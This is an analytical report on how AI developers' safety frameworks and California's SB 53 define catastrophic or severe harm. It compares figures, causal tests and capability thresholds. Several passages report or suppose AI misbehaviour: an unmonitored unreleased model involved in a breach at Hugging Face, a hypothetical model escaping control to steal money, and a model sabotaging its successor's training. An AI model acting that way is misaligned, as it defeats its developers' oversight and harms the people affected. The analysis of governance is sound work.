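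OpenAI chose to keep several dangers in its framework when no model was close to posing them, so it could not easily defend the decision by saying that no model is close to that level. The decision also looks inconsistent with its treatment of self-improvement, where it accepted an indirect and uncertain path to severe harm as sufficient.

Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, argued that persuasion could be existentially dangerous to individuals such as children. That is a reason to protect them, but it doesn't show that persuasion belongs in a policy about thousands of deaths.

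OpenAI still restricts persuasion in other ways. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the revision, mentions the Model Spec (the company's rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. According to Goldman and Kahn, OpenAI stopped assessing models for this risk before their release. Part of the old category remains in the research on long-range autonomy, which covers "social engineering", or tricking people into giving an attacker what they want. OpenAI's newer compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, also has a heading for harmful manipulation.

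### The argument for a high bar

OpenAI says in the 2025 footnote that it set the figures high so that the most severe risks receive attention "commensurate with their magnitude". It doesn't elaborate, but its procedures suggest why attention might be limited. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and may follow them with reviews by outside experts or studies in a biology laboratory. Staff then compile reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, which an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews. If OpenAI tracked many more categories of risk, it would probably examine each less thoroughly.

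If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A company can more credibly promise such a drastic step for dangers that might kill thousands of people than for every danger that might injure 51 people.

This is a good argument for spending most effort on the worst outcomes, but a weaker one for a cut-off, since OpenAI could give medium-sized dangers a lighter set of tests. It also leaves out probability. A one-in-ten chance of 500 deaths and a one-in-a-thousand chance of 50,000 deaths both have an expected toll of 50 deaths, but only the second outcome counts as severe harm under OpenAI's definition.

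OpenAI may not track dangers that fall between the legal thresholds and its own, meaning harm to between 51 and about 2,000 people, or damage of between just over $1 billion and about $200 billion. But OpenAI says in the same footnote that its "safety stack", meaning its safeguards as a whole, also covers many lesser harms.

How well a focus on the gravest outcomes also protects against smaller ones depends on the danger. Chemical weapons, for example, belong to a Tracked Category, and safeguards that stop a model from helping a novice make a nerve agent will work whether the attacker hopes to seriously injure 300 people or 30,000. But OpenAI prioritizes biological tests, because biological threats are potentially more severe, and uses the results as indicators for the whole category. A model that was much better at chemistry than at biology might therefore seem safer than it was, and smaller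 chemical harms could be watched less closely.

A radiological device that contaminated part of a city and seriously injured 200 people would fall under one of OpenAI's Research Categories. OpenAI says it builds safeguards against high-risk questions about such weapons and tests whether its models refuse them, which supports its claim that it also works on dangers outside the Tracked Categories. But it has set no capability threshold for radiological weapons that would require it to hold back a model.

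OpenAI's framework is least satisfactory for a model that escaped its developer's control and stole $5 billion. OpenAI studies autonomous replication, but it describes the danger as crimes that together amount to severe harm, and $5 billion is a small fraction of the hundreds of billions of dollars in that definition. The framework would still provide some protection, because it requires a report on safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer didn't intend) for a model with High or Critical capabilities in any Tracked Category. A model below those thresholds would not need a report.

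The footnote rebuts the charge that OpenAI ignores smaller disasters, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has committed to do anything specific about them. It refers to "many" lesser harms, not all, and doesn't list which ones the other safeguards cover. Outside the Tracked Categories, the framework generally doesn't commit OpenAI to withhold a model until its safeguards are good enough. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority just as AI systems approached them. A high severity threshold makes that easier, because a company can remove a danger from its strictest process while still regarding it as a problem.

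### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says stronger safeguards had become urgent because one of the company's models had been involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, and because its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the incident as a breach of Hugging Face's systems by an unreleased model, and reported that most of the framework dated back to 2023. The definition of severe harm and the five criteria, however, date from 2025.

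OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the severity definition or give a date for the new version. OpenAI says it wants to bring monitoring, alignment and security measures together across training and deployment, and to better reflect what future models can do and where they operate. These aims suggest a concern other than the size of a disaster. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Changing the number "thousands" in the severity definition would not have fixed that.

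In the 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached a Critical level. However, it placed Astra at that level on September 1 under the existing framework, and linked to the April 2025 announcement. Four weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", referring to structured, evidence-based arguments that a training run is safe to continue. It is unclear whether OpenAI intends to include these practices in the revised Preparedness Framework.

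OpenAI does not appear to have published the promised rewrite of its Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, so the 2025 wording still applies. The company's *Safety* newsroom page lists an updated Model Spec and a system for stopping AI workloads among its posts from October 7 to November 9, but no new framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes safeguards during research, internal use and public release.

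## Anthropic: from figures to a plain meaning

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a severity definition three months before OpenAI did. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on September 19, 2023, defined catastrophic risks in terms of large-scale devastation that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it (Anthropic, 2023). Its examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, nearly the same figures as OpenAI's. Version 3.4, from July 2026, no longer gives a general figure, and in it Anthropic expressly declines to adopt any legal definition.

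### "Directly caused" by a model

Anthropic introduced the 2023 figures with "for example", so it could have treated an attack that killed 900 people as large-scale devastation without contradicting itself. The examples also left out injuries, so a nerve agent that killed 40 people and blinded 5,000 would have matched neither of them unless it also caused enormous damage. Anthropic added in a footnote that the "long tail" of catastrophes, meaning rare, extreme outcomes, could be significantly worse than its figures.

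The causal test required that the harm be "directly caused by an AI model" and that it "wouldn't have occurred without it". "Directly" must have allowed for human involvement, because Anthropic listed deliberate misuse, such as individuals using a model to create weapons, as one of two general sources of catastrophic risk. According to the footnote, Anthropic wanted to exclude broader social processes in which AI might play an indirect role. If automation put millions of people out of work and the unrest that followed killed thousands, those deaths would have been outside the policy, though Anthropic considered such harms important.

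Anthropic's 2023 test requires that the harm would not have occurred without the model, which is much stricter than the "materially contribute" standard in California's SB 53. Suppose a team of trained chemists already knows how to make a nerve agent. A frontier model gives them expert-level help that they could not have found in public sources, cutting their work from a year to three months. They release the agent and kill 3,000 people. The attack meets SB 53's threshold for deaths and involves one of the kinds of conduct the law lists, and saving nine months of work is plausibly a material contribution. The attack does not meet Anthropic's test, because the chemists would have carried it out later without the model.

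Taken literally, Anthropic's test would also have covered fewer cases as more companies built capable models. An attacker who used one company's model could have used a rival's, so neither model would have been necessary. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic avoided this result by measuring risk against a baseline of older sources, such as search engines and textbooks, that excluded other companies' language models. It explained that a rival's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable.

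The policy's working rules were also less demanding than its definition. A model needed stronger safeguards if access to it would "substantially increase the risk" of deliberate catastrophe, for instance by lowering the cost of an attack. The model that helped the chemists might well have met that condition. This test is more practical to apply before a release, because a company can try to estimate whether its model makes attacks more likely, but nobody can know whether a particular future attack would have happened without the model.

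### Sixteen months without a definition

Anthropic removed both the figures and the causal test in October 2024. In version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of "catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, but it did not define the phrase, even in the glossary. The change log describes eleven notable changes but doesn't mention the removal of the definition.

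Without a general definition, readers had to infer how much harm Anthropic had in mind from the capability thresholds, which gave little indication. The weapons threshold covered a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It didn't specify a number of victims, so on its face it covered a crude chemical device that might kill five people as well as a pathogen that might kill five million.

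Anthropic admitted in a footnote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a list of the weapons capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards, treated the list as sensitive, and planned to share it with bodies such as government AI safety institutes. A detailed list of the most worrying capabilities could help an attacker, which is a good reason to keep it secret. But the public could no longer see how Anthropic distinguished a catastrophic weapon from a lesser one.

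Neither of the next two versions restored the definition. Version 2.1, from March 2025, added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes and split the threshold for automated AI research in two. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), from May, changed which company insiders its security measures had to guard against.

Anthropic also handled persuasion differently from OpenAI, which dropped it in 2025 because it did not meet OpenAI's criteria. In versions 2.0 and 2.2, Anthropic acknowledged the potential risks of highly persuasive models but considered the capability too poorly understood to include in its commitments. Under that reasoning, Anthropic could add persuasion once researchers understand it better, even if the harm involves no deaths.

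When SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic had to follow a legal definition of catastrophic risk, which it had adopted in a separate compliance framework. Its voluntary policy did not define the term.

### The footnote of February 2026

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and again defined "catastrophic risk", in the first footnote of version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The term now means risks of the "most severe potential harms" from advanced AI, such as threats to humanity's existence and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic uses it "in its plain meaning" and does not adopt any statutory definition. The company addresses laws that set specific thresholds, such as SB 53, in separate compliance documents.

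The policy's introduction says Anthropic made this separation to keep the document focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, rather than expand it to cover every legal obligation. That is a reason for not adopting California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic no longer has figures of its own, as it did in 2023.

The footnote specifies almost none of the six parts of a severity definition. It has no number of people, kind of injury, sum of money or minimum probability, and no rule on whether harm from separate events is added together. The causal link is now very loose, because the harm need only come "from advanced AI" rather than from a particular model. This fits Anthropic's argument in the same document that the overall danger depends on the combined actions of all developers.

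The footnote also seems narrower than the "plain meaning" of catastrophe. In ordinary English, a dam failure that kills 500 people is a catastrophe, but Anthropic's examples are far more extreme, and "most severe" suggests that lesser disasters don't count. In 2023 Anthropic illustrated catastrophe with thousands of deaths and mentioned worse outcomes in a footnote, whereas in 2026 it used the worst outcomes as the illustration. An attack that killed 5,000 people in one city would have matched the 2023 figures, but it would not threaten humanity's survival and might not destabilise any global system.

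The rest of the policy suggests that Anthropic would still count such an attack as catastrophic. One of its capability thresholds concerns models that help people with basic training produce known kinds of chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A known chemical weapon could kill thousands of people but could hardly endanger the whole species. If "catastrophic" covered only existential threats and global collapse, Anthropic would have little reason to include chemical weapons in that threshold. This is an inference from the structure of the policy.

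Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, repeats the footnote word for word. The updates in between changed other parts of the policy, including the threshold for automated AI research and the rules on outside review. Anthropic does not appear to have published a later version by early December 2026.

| Version | In effect from | What counts as catastrophic | General figures | Causal link | Yardstick for novel weapons |
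|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Large-scale devastation | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, as examples | Directly caused by a model, and would not have occurred without it | None |
| 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 | No definition | None | None | None |
| 3.0 to 3.2 | February 2026 | The most severe potential harms from advanced AI | None | "From advanced AI" | Far beyond COVID-19 |
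| 3.3 and 3.4 | May 2026 | Unchanged | None | Unchanged | Comparable to or worse than COVID-19 |

### The COVID-19 yardstick

Version 3 of the policy still measures severity in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which is separate from the threshold for known weapons. Anthropic compares the potential harm from novel weapons to that of the COVID-19 pandemic. In version 3.0, the weapons had to have the potential for catastrophic damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. A footnote in version 3.4 refers to events with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19".

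By official counts, COVID-19 killed about seven million people, and estimates based on excess deaths are at least twice as high. Even the official count is 3,500 times 2,000, the smallest number of deaths that "thousands" implies, and more than 100,000 times California's minimum of 51. Anthropic doesn't specify which count it means, and it writes of "consequences", so economic losses and social disruption might count as well. The comparison is vague, but it clearly means millions of deaths or something similarly bad.

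The lower yardstick probably dates from version 3.3, in May 2026, when Anthropic revised the novel-weapons threshold. The only explanation in its list of policy updates is that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists the revision.

Anthropic has relaxed the requirement for the size of the disaster but apparently tightened the one for the model's contribution, so the revised threshold isn't necessarily easier to reach. Under version 3.0, a model only had to give significant help to a group such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing. Under version 3.4, it must be able to replace scarce human expertise, enabling a well-resourced team to design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model that speeds up an expert team's work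 on a weapon far worse than COVID-19 might have met the old wording but not the new.

Setting the novel-weapons threshold by comparison with COVID-19 also leaves a gap. Suppose a model could take the place of a leading specialist and let a well-funded team design a new nerve agent capable of killing 20,000 people. The novel-weapons threshold would not cover this, because the death toll would be far below that of COVID-19. The threshold for known weapons concerns people with basic technical training, so it doesn't clearly cover the team either. OpenAI's definition would plainly count 20,000 deaths as severe harm. Anthropic could reply that its safeguards against ordinary chemical weapons would hinder this team too. That is plausible, but it depends on how well the safeguards work against experts.

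### What a definition without figures gains and loses

A definition without figures can cover harms that a count of deaths or dollars would miss. If a government used AI to take permanent control of its rivals without a war, few people might die and the world economy might grow. OpenAI's and California's figures would exclude that outcome, but it could easily count as a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic makes some use of this flexibility in its threshold for automated research, which refers to threats to international security and rapid disruptions to the global balance of power. Neither requires a minimum number of victims.

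Another threshold concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage "leading to irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". For example, a model might tamper with its successor's training. Nobody would be hurt at the time, and the later disaster might never happen. The 2023 definition did not fit this danger well, because the sabotage would cause harm only through a long chain of later events.

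However, a definition with figures would not necessarily exclude the sabotage case. A company can define severe harm as thousands of deaths and still worry about anything that makes those deaths more likely, as OpenAI does with AI self-improvement. The stronger argument for leaving out figures is that some harms, such as a bloodless seizure of power, never lead to mass death or enormous losses.

A broad definition permits a company to act but doesn't require it to. None of the four capability thresholds in version 3.4 specifically concerns cyberattacks or persuasion, although a model that could control public opinion could obviously destabilise global systems. Anthropic may have good reasons for both omissions, but the definition does little to help outsiders judge them, because one could argue that almost any large danger fits it or doesn't.

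Under the 2023 figures, a critic could point to a plausible attack that would kill 5,000 people and argue that Anthropic's policy required the company to consider it. Under version 3, Anthropic could answer that the attack is not among the most severe potential harms, and the critic would have no agreed standard to cite. The wording matters because Anthropic has made commitments that depend on it. For example, if Anthropic has a clear lead in developing highly capable models, it commits to delay its work as needed until it can make a strong argument that "catastrophic risk is contained". An outsider can't fully assess that argument without knowing which outcomes the company counts as catastrophic.

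The old figures were of limited use. They were examples, the rules that triggered safeguards didn't repeat them, and nobody could measure the toll of an attack that had not happened. But they gave outsiders a rough order of magnitude to argue from, and version 3 no longer gives one for known weapons or for the general definition.

Anthropic partly makes up for this with more disclosure. Version 3.4 requires a Risk Report every three to six months that includes the company's criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. Readers can therefore see which risks Anthropic chose, even if the policy doesn't specify in advance which ones it must assess. In some circumstances, outside reviewers must also examine a report's reasoning and publish their disagreements.

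*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes the reports as valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. That weakness is more serious when the definition is vague. When a company reports against a fixed standard, readers can at least look for gaps between the report and the standard, but Anthropic chooses both the standard and the evidence. Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that, because the policy asks for strong arguments and sets few specific tests, developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

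Anthropic could have kept most of the benefits with a short footnote saying that catastrophic risk includes, at a minimum, events that kill thousands of people, as well as comparably grave harms that a death count would not capture. SB 1047 similarly combined figures with a catch-all. Readers would still have disagreed about the catch-all, but they would have agreed that 5,000 deaths were enough to qualify.

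### The wording Anthropic recommends to lawmakers

For legislation, Anthropic favours a definition close to California's. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a set of proposals published in June and written mainly for the US federal government, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model "will materially contribute to significant death, injury, or damage". The definition contains no figures, but a footnote recommends aligning it with California's SB 53, which would add thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

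Lawmakers who copied only the main sentence, without the footnote, would leave out California's figures, its single-incident rule and its list of three kinds of conduct. A court would then have to decide what "significant death" means, and in ordinary speech one death is significant. The result would be closer to the European definition of systemic risk, which also relies on the word "significant".

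Either wording would replace Anthropic's strict 2023 causal test. The case of the chemists who saved nine months with a model's help would probably count under the proposed law, which requires only that the model contribute materially to the deaths.

Anthropic also lists four kinds of risk that developers would have to test for: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Unlike California's list of three kinds of conduct, this one omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it includes cyber operations even when a human meaningfully oversees the model. Because the list is separate from the definition of catastrophic risk, a model that could help cause a deadly chemical attack might meet the proposed law's definition without the developer having a specific duty to test for that risk. Anthropic's voluntary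 policy does cover chemical weapons.

The definition could have greater consequences than it does in California, where the main duties concern disclosure. Anthropic wants governments to be able to block or deter the release of dangerous models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Under one option in the framework, an agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or limits on existing models if an assessment found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" in one of the four categories. If lawmakers used California's figures to define that harm, a government could restrict a model over a possible attack with 60 victims, which Anthropic's voluntary policy would probably not treat as catastrophic.

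There is a reasonable case for this difference, since a company facing fines needs to know where the legal limit is, while a voluntary policy can focus on the worst outcomes and leave more to judgement. But the public also relies on voluntary promises, and it can't tell whether Anthropic has kept a promise about catastrophic risk if the company can decide afterwards what the term covers.

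## Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, also does not specify how large a disaster must be. Its voluntary *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is about "severe harm", the term that OpenAI uses, but gives no number of deaths or injuries and no sum of money. The glossary explains more than twenty terms but does not define "severe". Nothing in the framework supports using OpenAI's figures to interpret it.

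Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on April 17, 2026, and does not appear to have published a newer one by early December. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) already tied its thresholds to a heightened risk of severe harm. The list of changes in version 3.1 doesn't mention adding or dropping a figure.

### "Additional expected harm at severe scale"

Google DeepMind first identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm. It then sets a "critical capability level", its term for a capability threshold, at the minimum abilities a model would need to lead to harm in one of those ways. The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers a model that helps people with low to medium resources in certain "reference scenarios", "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" means compared with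 a world without generative AI. The thresholds for cyberattacks and manipulation have similar wording.

Expected harm normally means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, which makes the phrase ambiguous. If a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 1% to 2%, expected deaths rise by 100 a year. If "severe scale" describes the attack, the model surely reaches the threshold. If it describes the increase in expected harm, the answer depends on whether 100 deaths a year are severe. Many small attacks could together reach the threshold only under the second reading.

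The first reading fits the rest of the document better. In another threshold, Google DeepMind writes of "attacks that could result in significant but not severe harm", where "significant" and "severe" plainly describe the harm an attack does rather than an average over possible outcomes.

### Significant harm and severe harm

That other threshold belongs to a lower tier, called tracked capability levels, which Google DeepMind introduced in version 3.1. The threshold is the best clue to what "severe" means. An attack with a chemical or biological weapon can apparently do significant harm without being severe, so not all harm from such a weapon counts as severe. Google DeepMind doesn't define "significant" either, so readers can't tell how much harm would be severe. An attack that seriously injured 60 people would meet California's threshold, but Google DeepMind could put it in either tier.

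Google DeepMind says the new tier is meant to capture risks that may appear at a lower level of capability. The tier came three months after SB 53 took effect, so the company may also have wanted its framework to cover harm closer in scale to the lower figures in law, but the document doesn't give that as a reason.

A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that the company has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. For a model that reaches only a tracked level, an assessment of the remaining risk is enough.

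The lower tier is also incomplete. It covers the four listed kinds of weapons, and models stealthy enough that Google DeepMind can't rule out their significantly undermining human control, but it doesn't cover cyberattacks or manipulation. The headings of the October 2026 safety report on Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* likewise show that the company assessed the model against both tiers for weapons and loss of control, but only against the critical level for cyberattacks and manipulation. If a model could help hackers do $3 billion of damage, the critical level would apply only if Google DeepMind considered that damage severe. If the company considered it merely significant, the framework would have no threshold for it, though Google's other safety practices might still address the danger.

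### What the threat descriptions reveal

Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, which OpenAI dropped from its framework in 2025. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and applies it to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts. This suggests that harm can be severe without deaths or lost money. But the model's influence must lead to harm at severe scale, and the company doesn't list those contexts. The threshold might cover a stolen election, or only manipulation that ends in violence.

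Two more thresholds concern AI research and are defined without reference to harm. A model reaches the first if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second if it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Google DeepMind thinks these abilities make several other paths to severe harm more likely, and OpenAI takes a similar view of self-improvement.

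Google DeepMind recommends the same level of security for a model's weights when the danger is weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, and higher levels when it is automated research. These levels are a poor guide to how many people the company thinks each danger might kill, because they also depend on who would try to steal the model, how well society could defend itself and how much the security would slow innovation.

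So an outsider can learn the kinds of harm and their rough order, but not their size. If Google DeepMind classed 300 deaths as significant rather than severe, a critic could not show that it had misapplied its framework. The company acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new tier but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. Google DeepMind may have good reason to keep the reference scenarios secret, as Anthropic did with its list of weapons capabilities, but publishing the number of deaths that makes a scenario severe would not help an attacker.

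### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines catastrophic outcomes as having "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful impacts on humanity", which sounds close to Anthropic's description of threats to humanity's existence. However, the outcomes it lists are much less extreme. All three of its cybersecurity outcomes involve "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". One concerns scams against individuals or organisations, and the scenario for another includes holding a company to ransom or stealing its most valuable trade secrets. A $50 million loss would be significant to most companies but would not devastate humanity. Meta gives no figure that would clarify which description takes precedence.

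Meta distinguishes "medium-impact" from "high-impact" biological and chemical weapons, again without giving numbers. For loss of control, the outcomes it lists are that Meta loses the ability to evaluate a model before deployment or to monitor it in operation. The company assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow but doesn't describe that harm.

The most important change in this second version, dated April 7, 2026, is to the causal link required between a model and a threat scenario. In 2025 Meta asked mainly whether a model would "uniquely enable" the scenario, and it now asks whether the model would "substantially contribute" to it. Meta defines a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" and a substantial contributor as "a material factor", a phrase close to SB 53's "materially contribute". A model that only saved a team of expert chemists nine months probably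 would not have counted under the old test but probably would under the new one.

More models can reach the thresholds in the second version of Meta's framework, but the consequences are less strict. The first version required Meta to stop developing a model that reached the "critical" threshold and not to release one that reached the "high" threshold. The second version allows development and release to continue if Meta has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

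Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), updated in February, shares its name with OpenAI's compliance document. Microsoft's framework grew out of the voluntary commitments made in Seoul and covers threats to national security and "at-scale public safety risks". Its four risk levels depend mostly on the attacker's skill and the weapon's novelty. For instance, a model is high-risk if it gives "meaningful uplift" to someone with a general scientific education who wants to develop and deliver a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat, regardless of how many people that threat could kill. The levels describe severity only with adjectives, such as "highly dangerous" for a novel weapon and "highly disruptive or destructive" for a cyberattack.

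Microsoft screens any model within the scope of the EU's AI Act, SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which it describes in its change log as aligning the framework's scope with regulation. It also added manipulation and loss of control to its list of dangers, though it is still working out thresholds for them. It did not adopt the legal test for severe harm, with its figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* uses similar wording. According to METR, it sets thresholds for capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks" in weapons proliferation, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research.

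### xAI's hundred deaths

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of Grok, did choose a figure, and it was of the same order as those in the state laws. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published in August, the company wrote that it focused on requests posing a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of killing more than 100 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The deaths or damage had to come from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. xAI called these "catastrophic malicious use events".

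xAI's figures nearly match those in New York's original RAISE Act, but xAI counted only deaths, while New York also counted serious injuries. A nerve-agent attack that killed 40 people and gravely injured 400 would have met New York's definition but not xAI's, unless it also caused enough damage to meet xAI's threshold. xAI's figures also didn't cover harm from a model that escaped control, although loss of control is one of the two main risk categories in the same document.

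xAI did not simply copy a law that was already in force. The same words appear in a draft by xAI (2025) dated February 10, more than seven months before California enacted SB 53. The phrase "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" also appears in HB 3506, the Illinois bill with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, so xAI and the bill's drafters may have drawn on a common source. xAI does not explain why it chose 100.

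The figure offered little protection because xAI's decisions about releasing models did not depend on it. xAI used it to describe the user requests it most wanted its models to refuse. Its conditions for releasing a model were test scores, such as answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it did not derive those scores from a number of deaths. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, argued that the framework reduced risk very little. The post mainly criticized the release condition for misalignment, a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK, as having almost nothing to do with catastrophe.

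Less than a year later, xAI (2025) replaced that figure with SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, updated on December 30, 2025. The new definition lowered the threshold for the number of people harmed and added serious injuries and loss of control. However, it left out cyberattacks that humans direct step by step, which xAI's own definition had covered if they hit critical infrastructure.

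Unlike the December document, a document with the same title, effective June 30, 2026, gives no number of people or sum of money. In it, xAI (2026) refers to "severe or systemic harm" and takes its main terms from the European Code of Practice. xAI mentions "significance and severity thresholds" without specifying them. The June document doesn't state whether it replaces the December one, so it is unclear whether xAI still uses California's definition alongside the European wording.

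| Company | Term used | People | Money | Causal link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, April 2026 | Catastrophic outcomes | "Large-scale casualties" | "Significant financial loss" | Substantially contribute |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | At-scale public safety risks | No figure | No figure | Meaningful uplift |
| Amazon, as quoted by METR | Severe public safety risks | No figure in the quoted definition | No figure in the quoted definition | Could cause |
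| xAI, August 2025 (since superseded) | Catastrophic malicious use events | More than 100 deaths | Over $1 billion | A request poses a foreseeable and non-trivial risk |

### How many developers give a figure

METR's comparison of twelve published policies lists nine common elements, from capability thresholds to accountability, but not a definition of severe harm. At least three of the twelve companies have published their own general figures for such harm. OpenAI has done so since 2023. Anthropic did in 2023 and xAI in 2025, but neither still does. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft give no such figures in their current frameworks.

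Most large developers have not committed to any number that can be compared with a statute's. OpenAI's figure is in the thousands, and the only other company to publish one in 2025 chose a number much closer to the law's 50 people. Contrasting the law with an industry standard of thousands is therefore misleading.

The developers agree far more about the kinds of danger. METR found that the most common threat models were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Some descriptions of these threats convey scale fairly well without a figure. Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, refers to a non-expert making "a viable pandemic agent", which is less open to interpretation than "severe". A casualty figure would make little sense for other policies. The developer Cohere focuses on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, which can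 be grave without killing anyone.

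## Compliance documents that adopt the legal definition

SB 53 applies to a large frontier developer regardless of how its voluntary framework defines severe harm. A company whose own policy sets a much higher threshold, or none, therefore has to address the legal definition somewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a second document to do this and kept their original frameworks. xAI put the statutory definition into its only framework, at least for a time. Meta and Microsoft updated their existing frameworks without adopting the statutory definition.

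The law doesn't require a particular number of documents. Under the definition that Counsel Stack reproduces, any written set of technical and organisational procedures for handling catastrophic risks can be a frontier AI framework, whatever its title.

The need for a second document is a little surprising, because CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws, found that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what companies already did. SB 53 mirrors the practice of publishing a framework, but it does not use the severity definition of the one large developer that had a general figure in the thousands.

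### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026. OpenAI says the document is the framework that SB 53 requires and covers catastrophic risks "as defined under the TFAIA", an abbreviation of SB 53's formal name. It is also the public summary of the safety framework that OpenAI keeps under the European Code of Practice. In the document, OpenAI uses "systemic risk" for both California's catastrophic risks and Europe's systemic risks.

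OpenAI's Preparedness Framework remains in force. OpenAI says the framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk" and doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

The Preparedness Framework is stricter in some ways. It can cover a dangerous model trained with too little computing power to fall under either law, and it promises to halt development at a Critical threshold. But the legal definition of severe harm covers smaller attacks, including one with 51 victims.

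### "Fatalities" and "includes"

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says its definition of systemic risk "includes foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" from the company's most advanced models. Its example is a model materially contributing to a single incident with "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" in property losses. California's statute counts deaths and serious injuries together. If a group used a model's expert help to release a chemical weapon that killed 20 people and seriously injured 600, with little property damage, the attack would far exceed California's threshold but fall well below the figures in OpenAI's example.

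This looks like careless shorthand. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, summarised the statute in the same way, as did the synopsis of a 2025 California legislative analysis. But OpenAI's lawyers had the statute to work from, and xAI had quoted the definition accurately in a footnote five months earlier.

The error is most likely to mislead readers, inside and outside the company, who take the paraphrase as the definition and never look at the statute. It doesn't reduce OpenAI's legal duties, because a company can't narrow a statute by paraphrasing it. It also doesn't show that OpenAI ignores injuries. The document's introduction refers to the statutory definition, so the document still covers the attack that injured 600 people. OpenAI also says it checks incidents against the reporting criteria in the applicable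 laws, so the error doesn't necessarily affect its reports to the state.

The word "includes" makes OpenAI's definition open-ended. A risk of 30 deaths could count as a risk of severe harm, as could harm spread over several incidents. But OpenAI doesn't specify what else it would count, so it can consider smaller disasters but hasn't committed to doing so.

The Frontier Governance Framework doesn't define "severe harm," but the term can't have the meaning that OpenAI gives it in the Preparedness Framework. There it means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, whereas 51 deaths can be an example of it in the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI says the two documents "together describe" its practices, yet an attack that killed 300 people could count as severe harm under the Frontier Governance Framework and not under the Preparedness Framework.

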